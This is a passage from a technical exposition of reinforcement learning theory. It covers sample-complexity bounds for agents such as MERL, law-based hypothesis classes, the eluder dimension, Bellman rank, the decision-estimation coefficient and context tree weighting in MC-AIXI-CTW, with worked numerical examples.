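Suppose there are N levers, and in environment k only lever k gives a reward. An unrewarded pull rules out one environment. Whatever order the agent tries the levers in, the rewarding one may come last, after N − 1 unrewarded pulls. With 1,000 levers, that is 999 unrewarded pulls in the worst case and about 500 on average if every lever is equally likely to give the reward.

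The halving algorithm would make at most one mistake in this world. Until the agent finds the lever that gives a reward, all but one of the remaining environments predict a reward of 0 for whichever lever it pulls, so the algorithm predicts 0 almost every time. But these accurate predictions don't help the agent find the right lever. A wrong prediction by the majority removes at least half of the list, whereas an action that earns less than expected may remove only the one environment that led the agent to choose it.

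The other factor in the bound, L, reflects how long it can take to test a hypothesis. Suppose the right lever gives a reward only from the 21st consecutive pull onward. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, an optimistic agent that tries the right lever last has 999 × 21 = 20,979 bad steps, nearly half of what the bound allows.

### Environments with chance

In a stochastic environment, a single observation rarely rules out a hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter's agent for this case removes an environment when the probability it assigned to the observations so far falls below a fraction z of the highest probability assigned by any remaining environment. With N environments on the list, the chance of ever removing the true one is at most z(N − 1). This is because, when the true environment generates the data, the ratio of a false environment's probability to the true one's starts at 1 and its expected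 value never rises, so the ratio has at most a chance z of ever reaching 1/z. With 1,000 environments, z = 1/20,000 keeps the total risk just below 5%. If the true environment stays on the list, the agent eventually comes within any chosen epsilon of the best value, but the proof doesn't limit how many bad steps it takes first.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a limit for a different agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). The limit is a bound on sample complexity, so it holds with probability at least 1 − delta for some small delta. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the formal definition of sample complexity to Kakade (2003).

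MERL takes epsilon and delta as inputs and looks d steps ahead, where

d = ln(8/(epsilon(1 − gamma)))/(1 − gamma)

This is far enough for all later rewards together to be worth at most epsilon/8. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, d is about 67. At each decision MERL

- finds the best policy for each remaining environment,
- finds, for each of these policies, the two environments that give it the highest and the lowest d-step value,
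- selects the policy for which these two values are furthest apart,
- follows that policy for d steps if the gap is more than epsilon/4, and compares the return with both forecasts,
- otherwise takes one step of the best policy for the first environment left on the list.

MERL can exploit safely when the gap is small. Let P be the best policy in the true environment and Q the policy MERL follows, which is the best one in the first environment on the list. P's value in the first environment is at most epsilon/4 below its value in the true environment. Q does at least as well as P in the first environment, and Q's value in the true environment is at most epsilon/4 below its value in the first. Allowing another epsilon/8 for rewards beyond d steps puts Q's value in the true environment within 5/8 of epsilon of the best value.

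A step of this kind can still be bad if MERL is likely to abandon Q and start exploring soon afterwards. Lattimore and colleagues bound the number of these steps by bounding the number of explorations. If MERL were often likely to explore soon, it would usually explore more times than the bound allows.

### Why MERL judges environments by their returns

Earlier algorithms for simpler environments count how often each action leads from one state to another, and reject hypotheses whose probabilities don't fit the counts. The agent has to revisit the same state many times for this to work. In an arbitrary environment the whole history matters, and no history ever occurs twice. But every environment on the list forecasts a return for any policy after any history, so MERL can add up forecast errors across otherwise unrelated situations.

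After each exploration, MERL adds (1 − gamma) × (forecast − return) to a running total for the environment with the high forecast, and (1 − gamma) × (return − forecast) to one for the environment with the low forecast. As long as the true environment is on the list, the true expected return lies between the two forecasts. Neither total then falls on average, and at least one of them rises by half the gap or more, multiplied by 1 − gamma. The true environment's own total has no tendency to rise. MERL removes an environment when its total over n explorations reaches

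√(2n × ln(n/δ₁))

where δ₁ is a small number that depends mainly on delta and N. The true environment's total is very unlikely to drift that far by chance. MERL keeps separate totals for gaps of different sizes, so that large errors don't get lost among many small ones.

For example, suppose N = 1,000, gamma = 0.9, epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0.05, the two forecasts are 6 and 2, and the low one is correct. The total for the wrong environment rises by 0.4 per exploration on average, and MERL removes it after about 310 explorations. If the gap between the forecasts were 0.025, the smallest that leads MERL to explore, removing it would take about 11 million explorations. The number of explorations grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

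The proof is difficult because MERL can't identify which of the two forecasts was wrong. A false environment may also forecast correctly in many of its comparisons, which adds to the count without raising its total. Lattimore and colleagues still show that some false environment must eventually accumulate enough errors for MERL to remove it.

### Upper and lower bounds for MERL

With probability at least 1 − delta, the number of bad steps is at most of order

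N/(epsilon²(1 − gamma)³) × log²(N/(delta × epsilon(1 − gamma)))

if smaller logarithmic factors are left out. The full theorem also contains a constant of 2^16, or 65,536. In the example above, N/(epsilon²(1 − gamma)³) is 100 million, but the full bound comes to about 7 × 10^17. An agent that took a billion steps per second would need more than 20 years to take that many. The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how the difficulty grows with N, epsilon and gamma, but it doesn't predict how well MERL would do on an actual list.

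No agent can improve on this bound for every list, except by constant and logarithmic factors. To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues describe N environments with four states and N actions. At the one state where the choice of action matters, each action leads by chance to a good or a bad state. In environment k, the probability of reaching the good state is epsilon(1 − gamma) higher for action k than for the others. Since the good state is worth up to 1/(1 − gamma) more than the bad one, action k is worth about epsilon more than the rest.

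Detecting a difference of x between two probabilities takes on the order of 1/x² trials, so testing each action takes about 1/(epsilon²(1 − gamma)²) trials. Each trial lasts about one effective horizon, 1/(1 − gamma) steps, and there are N actions to test. Multiplying these gives N/(epsilon²(1 − gamma)³) steps. In the running example, the agent must detect a difference of 0.01, which takes about 10,000 trials of 10 steps for each of 1,000 actions, or 100 million steps. The exact lower bound has a further factor of log(1/delta).

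This result concerns the hardest lists, and many lists of the same length are far easier. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. With 10 states, 2 actions and deterministic transitions, there are 10^20 possible environments, but an agent that can reach every state only has to check 20 transitions. Each check removes every environment that is wrong about that transition. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) reports that if transitions are random and the agent acts in episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of S × A × H³/epsilon² episodes, up to logarithms, for S states and A actions. Classes built from laws, which are partial hypotheses about single features of the next observation, have a similar advantage.

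### Infinite classes

Some infinite classes can be reduced to a finite list. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have between them after any history. If a class is compact under this distance, then for every epsilon it has an epsilon-cover, a finite set of balls of radius epsilon that together contain the class. MERL can then keep its totals for balls instead of single environments. After each exploration, it records the smallest error of any environment in each of the two balls it is comparing. The ball that contains the true environment therefore stays on the list with high probability. The earlier bound still holds, but N is now the number of balls and the accuracy is 2 × epsilon instead of epsilon.

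The number of balls can be very large. Suppose one lever gives a reward with an unknown probability, and another is known to give a reward half the time. If two environments differ by at most x in the probabilities they give at each step, their values differ by at most x/(1 − gamma)². With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, x can be 0.001, so 500 evenly spaced probabilities cover every possibility for the unknown lever. The same method needs 500^10 balls, or about 10^27, for ten unknown levers, although an agent could test the levers one by one.

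Some classes that are not compact admit no finite bound. A construction from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows why. In one environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. For every number T, another environment is identical until step T. After that, once the agent has gone down enough times in a row, down gives a reward of 1 from then on. With gamma = 0.9, the third down in a row is enough. Two steps without reward followed by a reward of 1 forever are worth 8.1, compared with 5 for always going up.

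Suppose an agent has only finitely many bad steps in the environment where down never pays. Going down three times in a row lowers its value from 5 to at most 3.6, so it must eventually stop doing that. If it stops before step T, it never discovers that down would pay in the environment that changes at T, and it falls at least 3.1 short at every step from then on. So no agent has finitely many bad steps in all of these environments. With a finite number of environments, the agent could wait until the last possible change and then test down once, but with infinitely many it has to keep testing forever. Each of these environments is computable, so there is also no finite bound on bad steps for the class of all computable environments, which AIXI uses.

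### Does MERL explore the wrong things?

Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL may explore options that cannot be best. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 in every remaining environment and another returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent has no reason to try the first option, but one that looks for the largest disagreement between environments would choose it.

As Lattimore and colleagues wrote the algorithm, however, MERL only considers policies that are best in at least one remaining environment. The option that returns at most 0.3 is never best, so MERL would not try it. But MERL can still choose its experiments wastefully. Suppose option A returns 0.6 and option B returns 0.5 in one environment, while A returns 0 and B returns 0.9 in the other. MERL tries A because the forecasts for A are further apart. An optimistic agent tries B, which also reveals the true environment and returns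 at least 0.5.

Sunehag and Hutter therefore combined MERL's removal test with an optimistic choice of actions. They proved a bound of order N/epsilon², up to logarithms, for this agent when gamma = 0, where only the next reward counts. For larger gamma they conjecture that it matches MERL's bound, but they expect the proof to be even harder than MERL's. The optimistic agent seems the more sensible design, although MERL has the stronger theorem.

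### What a low error count leaves out

An agent can achieve a low sample complexity by ruining its own prospects, because the measure compares the agent with the best policy from its current history, including any damage it has already done. Suppose the world with 1,000 levers also has a button that stops all rewards forever. An agent that presses the button at once has one bad step. Every policy is then worth 0, so the agent's own policy counts as optimal. An agent that looks for the right lever may have 999 bad steps and so scores far worse. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out in 2011 that an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and they considered this unavoidable when environments may contain traps.

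Lattimore and colleagues reply that the fault is in the criterion, not in MERL, which does not seek out traps to lower its count. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) defends a related standard. It accepts that no agent can guarantee bounded regret when there are many traps, but argues that an agent can still do as well as possible from wherever it ends up. Sunehag and Hutter want the error bound to apply only to agents that also choose rationally. Their optimistic agent would never press the button, because no environment on its list offers a reward for doing so.

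An agent that chooses rationally can still fall into a trap. In the earlier choice between X and Y, either of which may be the trap, an optimistic agent picks one. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first exclude every action that leads to disaster in some environment on its list, then be optimistic about the rest. This may exclude the best action, and in the example it excludes both X and Y. The bounds are most informative when the agent can always recover from its mistakes, because its past actions then do not change the best value it can achieve.

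Sample-complexity bounds also do little to limit errors smaller than epsilon. MERL, for instance, may settle on a policy that stays 5/8 of epsilon short of optimal forever. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) criticizes such bounds, usually called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, for this reason. It proposes Uniform-PAC, which requires a single algorithm to satisfy a bound for every epsilon at once. The optimistic agent for deterministic environments already does this, because it never uses epsilon in its decisions. But *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even a Uniform-PAC algorithm may follow a very bad policy at some very late step.

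*Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) objects that an algorithm designed for a fixed failure probability delta can, with constant probability, make infinitely many errors. This objection applies to MERL, which never restores an environment it has removed. If it removes the true environment by bad luck, it may act badly forever.

Designing for the worst case also has a practical drawback. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) argues that an agent whose exploration settings come from PAC theory will probably explore too much, because it behaves as though it were in the hardest environment of its size. With constants as large as MERL's, the agent could spend its entire working life exploring.

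### The cost of planning

All these bounds apply to the number of steps in the environment, not to the computation between them. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that MERL's running time can be arbitrarily large. Even if each environment's probabilities can be computed in constant time, finding the best policy takes time exponential in the horizon. With two actions and deterministic outcomes, an optimistic agent that looks 44 steps ahead has about 18 trillion action sequences to compare for each environment. If each action can have two outcomes, there are about 2 × 10^40 possible histories over MERL's 67 steps.

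Sunehag and Hutter accept that an agent will often have to plan over a much shorter horizon than its designer cares about. They see this as another reason to make the agent optimistic, because an agent that maximizes expected reward over a short horizon has little incentive to explore. With gamma = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.1, the optimistic agent needs to look only 5 steps ahead and compare 32 action sequences per environment. But the bound then covers little beyond the rewards of those few steps, and Sunehag and Hutter warn that highly undesirable strategies can sometimes satisfy such a guarantee.

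## Large classes built from a few laws

If exactly one of 20 levers gives a reward, the agent may have to rule out 19 of the 20 possible environments one pull at a time. If any number of the levers may give a reward, including none, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible environments, but the agent still wastes at most 19 pulls. Once 19 levers have given nothing, either the last one gives a reward or every policy is equally good. The second class is over 50,000 times larger than the first but no harder to learn, because each pull of a new lever rules out half of the remaining environments.

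### Laws and the environments they generate

Sunehag and Hutter use partial hypotheses to describe classes like this. They treat each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law is a rule that takes the history and the agent's next action and predicts some features of the next observation, leaving the rest blank. For example, "pulling lever 7 gives a reward of 1" predicts only the reward, and only after that action.

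A set of laws is

- complete if, after every history and action, at least one of its laws predicts each feature,
- coherent if no two of its laws ever predict different values for the same feature.

A set with both properties settles every feature of every observation, so it defines exactly one deterministic environment. The designer starts with a larger collection of laws, many of which contradict each other. This collection generates the class of environments defined by its complete and coherent subsets. For the levers, the collection has 40 laws, two for each lever. A complete and coherent subset takes one law from each pair, so there are 2^20 such subsets.

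### Counting laws instead of environments

Suppose the collection has n laws, and l is the smallest number of them that can define a complete environment. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the optimistic agent, which always acts on the most favourable environment the data still allow, has at most

(n − l) × ln(1/(epsilon(1 − gamma)))/(1 − gamma)

bad steps. This is their earlier bound with n − l in place of N − 1, and only the count of contradictions in the proof changes. Each contradiction refutes at least one law. The true environment consists of at least l laws, which never fail, so the agent can refute at most n − l laws and meets at most n − l contradictions.

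Their example is an environment that shows the same list of binary features at every step. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 such environments, but 40 laws generate them all, one for each value of each feature. Each environment uses 20 of these laws, so the agent meets at most 20 contradictions. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, each contradiction accounts for at most about 46 bad steps, which gives a bound of about 920 bad steps, compared with about 48 million for the bound based on the number of environments.

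The agent behaves as before. An environment agrees with the data if and only if all its laws do, so removing refuted laws leaves the same environments as removing contradicted environments. The theorem only gives a tighter limit on the agent's errors, and even 920 is a loose limit here. The first observation shows all 20 features at once, so it refutes every false law and there is never a second contradiction. The lever example comes closer to the limit because each pull tests only one lever.

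Any list of N environments is also a collection of N laws that each predict everything, so l is 1 and the new bound equals the old one. The gain comes entirely from classes with far more environments than laws, which Sunehag and Hutter consider the only option for practical general agents. They note that learning classifier systems, a much older heuristic approach, also combine many rules of limited scope, although the rules mostly predict returns rather than observations.

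A class of a million environments can still leave out something simple. None of the 40 laws allows a feature to alternate between 0 and 1. If a feature does alternate, the agent refutes both laws for that feature within two steps and has no complete environment left.

### Why laws in an environment must agree

A coherent set of laws can't contain both a general law and an exception to it. For a building with ten doors, for example, it can't contain both "doors open when pushed" and "door 3 stays shut when pushed". People easily combine such laws by letting the specific one override the general one.

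Suppose environments could combine a general law with a specific one, with the specific law taking precedence. If the agent pushes door 3 and it stays shut, the general law has made a false prediction. The agent can't discard that law, because it may be right about the other nine doors and so belong to the true environment. It can discard only the environments that apply the general law to door 3. A contradiction then no longer eliminates a law, so the number of laws no longer limits the number of contradictions.

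The designer can restore coherence by writing the exceptions into the general law. If any of the ten doors may be an exception, this takes 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the law, and the bound allows 1,023 contradictions. Giving each door its own pair of laws generates the same class from 20 laws, and the bound falls to ten contradictions. The choice of laws therefore matters as much as the choice of class. With separate laws, though, the agent learns nothing about the tenth door from the other nine.

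### Laws with chance

One wrong prediction permanently rules out a deterministic law, but much of the world is uncertain. In *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) handle this by leaving some features to a separate probability model. In their example, deterministic laws predict that certain actions take an agent from its office to the coffee machine, and the probability model gives the chance that the machine is crowded, given features such as the time and day. The agent may also start with false laws, such as one predicting that going into the kitchen takes it to the street. Only the deterministic predictions can be refuted, so the number of laws still limits the number of errors. Sunehag and Hutter assume that the agent already has the right features and probabilities.

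*Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) extends the approach to stochastic laws, again with bounds linear in the number of laws. Factorization here means that a law may predict only some features, and localization means that it may apply only in some contexts. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to test a law repeatedly, but the same tests count for every environment that contains the law. For example, a hundred pulls of lever 7 are evidence about the law "lever 7 pays 60% of the time", whatever the other 19 levers do.

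*One Life to Learn* (2025) drops coherence and models an environment with many small programs, each a law that applies only in some situations. When several laws predict the same feature, the model combines their predictions using learned weights. Training pushes the weights of bad laws towards zero. A general rule and its exception can therefore coexist, but the system loses the permanent refutation of laws that Sunehag and Hutter's deterministic bound depends on.

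### Markov decision processes

Each transition in a Markov decision process can have its own laws. The earlier example, with 10 states, 2 actions and deterministic transitions, had 10^20 possible environments. If the agent knows the reward in each state, laws of the form "in state s, action a leads to state s′" generate them all. There are 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 such laws, and a complete environment consists of 20. The theorem's bound is 180 contradictions, or about 8,300 bad steps. The actual maximum is 20 contradictions, because each transition the agent observes refutes nine laws at once.

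The same gap appears when transitions are random. Suppose each of the 20 combinations of state and action leads to one of two known states with an unknown probability. At the accuracy used before, a straightforward cover of this class for MERL has 500^20, or about 10^54, balls. Doubling the number of states squares the number of balls but only doubles the bound that Steier reports for Markov decision processes.

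Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that a natural cover makes their bound exponential in the number of states, while the true dependence is at most quadratic. Their analysis treats each ball in the cover as a separate hypothesis to test, but a visit to one state is evidence about that state's transitions in every environment, so it counts against a large part of the class at once. They leave open whether MERL or some variant does much better on these problems than its bound guarantees.

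When a state has many parts, even the number of states can overstate how much an agent has to learn. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) gives the example of a production line where each machine is influenced only by its direct neighbours. Ten machines with five possible conditions each have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, joint states. But the next condition of a machine in the middle depends only on its own condition and those of its two neighbours, which makes 125 cases, and a machine at either end has 25. For each action, the agent has to learn 1,050 small distributions instead of 9.8 million large ones. Several algorithms use this structure to learn from a number of samples polynomial in the number of parameters of the small distributions, provided they know in advance which machines influence which.

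### The eluder dimension

Laws and states are useful units when the designer can write the class in terms of them. Learning theorists have also looked for measures that apply to any class, such as the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how long a false hypothesis can keep fitting the data and still be wrong about the next action.

Suppose each hypothesis f gives the expected reward of every action, and f* is the true one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines the eluder dimension at tolerance epsilon as the length of the longest sequence of actions a_1, a_2, ..., a_d such that, for every position t, some f in the class satisfies

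|f(a_t) − f*(a_t)| > epsilon, and
the sum of (f(a_i) − f*(a_i))² over all i < t is at most epsilon²

So f is nearly right about all the earlier actions but wrong about action t. The hypothesis f may differ at each position.

If exactly one of 1,000 levers gives a reward, the eluder dimension is 999. After any number of unrewarded pulls, some hypothesis still fits all of them and wrongly predicts a reward from the next lever. With a million levers, each labelled with three known numbers, the reward could instead be a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. This class is infinite, but pulling three levers with independent labels determines the weights and hence the reward of every other lever. The eluder dimension is 3 if measurements are exact. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) reports that with a tolerance of epsilon and d numbers per lever, the eluder dimension is at most of order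 d × log(1/epsilon). Polynomials of limited degree also have a bounded eluder dimension.

The eluder dimension limits how often an optimistic agent's forecast for its chosen action can be much too high, because each such error means that a hypothesis that fits the earlier data fails on that action. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses this limit to bound the number of rounds its algorithm needs. For N reward functions with eluder dimension d, the regret of an optimistic agent over T rounds is at most of order √(d × T × ln N), up to logarithmic factors. N appears only inside a logarithm, as it does when the agent only has to predict.

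The eluder dimension can be very large even for simple functions. A ReLU neuron, a basic unit of many neural networks, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that the eluder dimension of a single such neuron is exponential in the number of input dimensions. The neuron can be set to output zero except for inputs close to one direction, and a space with many dimensions has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. An optimistic agent therefore faces a problem like a row of levers of which only one gives a reward. The same work shows that a different algorithm can do better on this class. A large eluder dimension thus means that the standard analysis of optimism gives a poor guarantee, but other methods may still learn the class quickly.

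### Bellman rank

Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced Bellman rank in 2017 for agents that act in episodes of H steps. The hypotheses are candidate value functions, which forecast the remaining reward after any action in any situation without describing the whole environment. A correct forecast equals, on average, the next reward plus the forecast at the following step. Any difference is called the Bellman error.

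Each step of the episode has a table with one row and one column for every candidate. To fill in an entry, the agent follows the row candidate's best policy up to that step, then acts as the column candidate recommends, and records the column candidate's average Bellman error. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums produce all the others. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among the H tables.

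Suppose a robot moves between 10 rooms and sees a camera image at each step. There may be billions of possible images, but the image depends only on the room. The next room depends only on the current room and the action. The robot's earlier policy therefore affects an entry only by changing how likely the robot is to be in each room. Every row is a weighted sum of the same 10 lists of numbers, so the Bellman rank is at most 10.

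Jiang and colleagues' algorithm follows the most optimistic remaining candidate. If the reward falls short of the forecast, this candidate must have a positive Bellman error at some step under its own policy. The algorithm then estimates every candidate's error for that row and removes those whose error is not close to zero. If the errors were known exactly, the remaining candidates would have zero error in every row tested so far, and therefore in every weighted sum of those rows. The next failure must come from a row that is not such a sum, which can happen at most 10 times for each step. With 20-step episodes, the robot fails at most 200 times, however many candidates there are.

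When the errors are estimated, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the Bellman rank, H, the number of actions and 1/epsilon, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The guarantee assumes the true optimal value function is among the candidates.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

An optimistic agent can overlook an action that gives information but no reward. Suppose the row of 1,000 levers also has a display that shows the number of the paying lever, and looking at it takes one round and gives no reward. The agent never looks, because it always believes the next lever it chooses will pay. It may therefore waste 999 rounds when one would be enough. The eluder dimension of the reward functions is still 999, because the display does not affect the rewards.

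The decision-estimation coefficient takes such information into account. It starts from the agent's current estimate of what each action produces, and a small radius r. The agent picks a probability distribution p over its actions. An adversary then picks an environment M from the class, subject to one condition: when actions come from p, the average of D² between the estimate and M must be at most r². Here D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The coefficient is

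the minimum over p of the maximum over M of (best expected reward in M − expected reward of p in M)

If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose its actions so that every environment either looks clearly different from the estimate or gives the agent nearly the best reward.

Without the display, suppose the agent estimates that no lever pays. Environment k differs from this estimate only at lever k, where D² is 1, so its average D² is the probability of pulling lever k. If r² is below 1/1,000, the agent can pull all levers with equal probability. Every environment then differs too much from the estimate for the adversary to use it, so the coefficient is zero. If r² is 1/1,000 or more, the agent must give some lever a probability of at most 1/1,000. The adversary makes that lever pay, and the coefficient is at least 0.999. With the display, suppose the estimate gives every number an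 equal chance of appearing. Each environment then has a D² of about 0.97 when the agent looks at the display, so the agent can exclude them all by looking with a probability only slightly above r².

In each round of the matching algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, an estimator predicts what each action will produce, and the agent draws its action from the distribution p that achieves the minimum. The regret depends on the coefficient and the estimator's total error. For N environments, the average error per round can be as low as about (ln N)/T. For the levers without a display, this error falls below 1/1,000 after about 7,000 rounds, ignoring constants, so the time needed is again roughly proportional to N.

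Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, describe the resulting upper and lower bounds on the best achievable regret as nearly matching, and extend the coefficient to hypotheses that are credal sets. The coefficient's lower bound applies to every algorithm, whereas the eluder dimension and Bellman rank give upper bounds for particular methods. The coefficient is therefore the best of the three measures for judging whether a class is hard to learn, although it is usually the hardest to calculate.

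### Few samples, much computation

None of these measures limits how much an agent must compute. Suppose a lock takes 100 bits and gives the agent a reward if the bits satisfy a logical formula. The agent knows the formula, so its class contains only the true environment and the optimistic agent's error bound is zero. But to choose the bits it has to solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Checking all 2^100 combinations at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

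Laws reduce part of the agent's computation. In the example with 20 constant features, the agent can check 40 laws after an observation instead of a million environments, but it still has to find the combination of surviving laws that allows the highest reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2013) suggest treating this as one planning problem, in which the agent chooses the laws that apply at the next step along with its action. This avoids planning separately for each environment, but gives the agent many more options at each step. While all 20 features are unknown, it can choose the next observation in 2^20 ways.

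The production line has a similar problem. Its 1,050 small distributions may be quick to learn, but a table of values would need an entry for each of the 9.8 million joint states. Some analyses avoid this problem by assuming an oracle planner, a subroutine that supplies good policies, and not counting the computation needed to find them. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't need an oracle. Instead, it restricts the environment further by assuming that the value function is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on only a few parts of the state. This makes computation feasible because the algorithm can deal with the parts one after another instead of listing all their combinations.

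The decision-estimation coefficient is difficult to use in episodic problems because an "action" is a whole policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are 2^200 deterministic policies that choose by state and step, and the algorithm has to find the best distribution over them in every round. Appel and Kosoy apply their version of the method to Markov decision processes in which an adversary can vary the transitions within limits the agent has to learn. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, their regret bound is of order H√(S³ × A × T), up to logarithms. An earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T with a polynomial dependence on H, S and A.

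## Context trees: a very large class that can be computed

Structured classes can greatly reduce an agent's errors, but they may still take too much computation to use. Context trees solve the learning part of this problem. The number of trees of depth at most 32 has about 760 million digits, yet an agent can average over all of them by updating 33 nodes for each bit it sees. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses this method in an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW, intended as a practical approximation to AIXI. AIXI's class contains all computable environments, while MC-AIXI-CTW's contains only those in which the last D bits of the history are enough to predict the next one.

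### Prediction suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree gives the probability of the next bit from the most recent ones. To use it, a predictor starts at the root and reads the history backwards, taking one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree of depth 2 might have three leaves:

- if the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9,
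- if the last two bits were 10, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3,
- if the last two bits were 00, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.6.

After 1110, the last bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, so the probability is 0.3. After any history that ends in 1, the last bit alone determines the probability.

Let N(D) be the number of tree shapes of depth at most D, ignoring the probabilities at the leaves. A tree is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees of depth at most D − 1. Since any two subtrees can go together,

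N(D) = N(D − 1)² + 1

With N(0) = 1, this gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 0 to 5. Each further level roughly doubles the number of digits.

### Context tree weighting

Frans Willems and colleagues published context tree weighting in 1995 as a method of data compression. The algorithm keeps one full tree of depth D, in which each node stands for a context, such as "the last two bits were 10". Each node stores how many 0s and how many 1s have followed its context. After a zeros and b ones, the node's own estimate that the next bit is 1 is

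(b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1)

This is Laplace's rule with smaller starting counts. Multiplying the estimates for all the bits that followed the context gives K, the probability that the node would have assigned to those bits on its own. The node also has a mixed probability P. At depth D, P equals K. At every other node,

P = ½ × K + ½ × P₀ × P₁

where P₀ and P₁ are the mixed probabilities of its two children. The first term is for trees that stop at this node and treat its context as a leaf. The second is for trees that split it by looking one bit further back.

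Suppose D is 1 and the sequence is 0 followed by 10101010, with the first bit serving only as context. The root counts four 0s and four 1s, so its K is about 0.0011. One child counts the four 1s that came after a 0, and the other counts the four 0s that came after a 1, so each has a K of about 0.27. Their product is about 0.075, which gives the tree that splits 98.6% of the total weight. That tree predicts a 1 next with probability 0.9 and the single leaf predicts it with probability 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.89.

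For deeper trees, P₀ and P₁ are averages over all possible subtrees. Multiplying them produces one term for every pair of subtrees, so the root's P includes each tree of depth at most D exactly once. A tree's prior weight is a product with one factor of ½ for each of its nodes above depth D. When D is 2, the tree with a single leaf has weight ½ and the other four trees have weight ⅛ each. The root's P is therefore an exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees, and the algorithm computes it without listing them.

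A new bit changes the counts only at nodes whose context matches the current history. These nodes form one path from the root to depth D, so the algorithm updates D + 1 nodes. Weighting stopping and splitting equally is convenient, but other weights also work. *bacontrees* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, allows different weights at each node and includes context tree weighting as a special case.

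### The excess loss depends on the true tree

If the bits come from a tree with m leaves and prior weight w, the mixture's logarithmic loss over n bits (with n at least m) exceeds that of the true tree by at most

ln(1/w) + m × (½ ln(n/m) + ln 2)

The first term accounts, as usual, for not knowing which hypothesis is true. The second accounts for having to estimate the probabilities at the leaves. A tree with m leaves has 2m − 1 nodes, so w is at least 1/2^(2m − 1), and both terms depend on the size of the true tree rather than the number of trees in the class. If the prior gave equal weight to all trees of depth at most 32, the first term alone would be more than 1.7 billion.

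*On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) compares this guarantee with a lower bound proved by Jorma Rissanen. Both have the same leading term, about ½ ln n for each leaf, so the guarantee can't be improved much.

In the sequence that repeats 110100100010, the last five bits always determine the next one, and a tree with 12 leaves is enough to represent it. With D = 32, this tree has a weight of 1/2^23. Over 1,200 bits the bound is 51.9, which allows at most 74 wrong guesses. For the class of all periodic sequences, the limit was only 19, however long the sequence. Context trees have a weaker guarantee here because they also have to allow for noise, which the periodic class rules out.

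Context trees do much better than a single coin on the growing runs of heads and tails. After 63 flips, context tree weighting with D = 1 has a loss of about 21.9, about half that of Laplace's rule. This is not far above 18.2, the loss of the predictor with a built-in assumption that flips tend to repeat.

### From predicting bits to acting

MC-AIXI-CTW writes its history as a string of bits. Actions are part of the context, but the agent doesn't predict them. It keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the next observation and reward. In noughts and crosses, for example, it uses 18 bits for the board and 3 for the reward, so it keeps 21 trees. This lets the agent learn about one part of an observation separately from the others, as laws about single features do.

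Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates of a policy's value become accurate if context trees of the chosen depth can represent the environment. For any fixed policy and planning horizon, the expected squared errors over b steps add up to at most a constant times log b. They also argue that the average reward approaches the best possible in environments without traps if the agent lives long enough and plans over its whole remaining life. They say this second argument is not completely rigorous. Unlike the bound for MERL, neither result limits the number of bad steps.

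The guarantee about average reward also assumes much more planning than the agent can do. The cheese maze, one of the test problems, has 4 actions and 16 possible observations, so looking 8 steps ahead means comparing 64^8, or about 280 trillion, possible futures, even before counting different rewards.

MC-AIXI-CTW therefore samples futures with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation it

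- starts from the real history and chooses actions that have a high average return so far or that it has rarely tried,
- draws each observation and reward from its context trees, bit by bit,
- chooses the remaining actions at random once it reaches a situation it has not simulated before,
- adds the total reward to the averages for every situation it passed through.

During each simulation, the agent updates its context trees with the imagined bits, so that it can plan for what it would learn along the way. It undoes these updates before starting the next simulation. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the true values under the agent's model.

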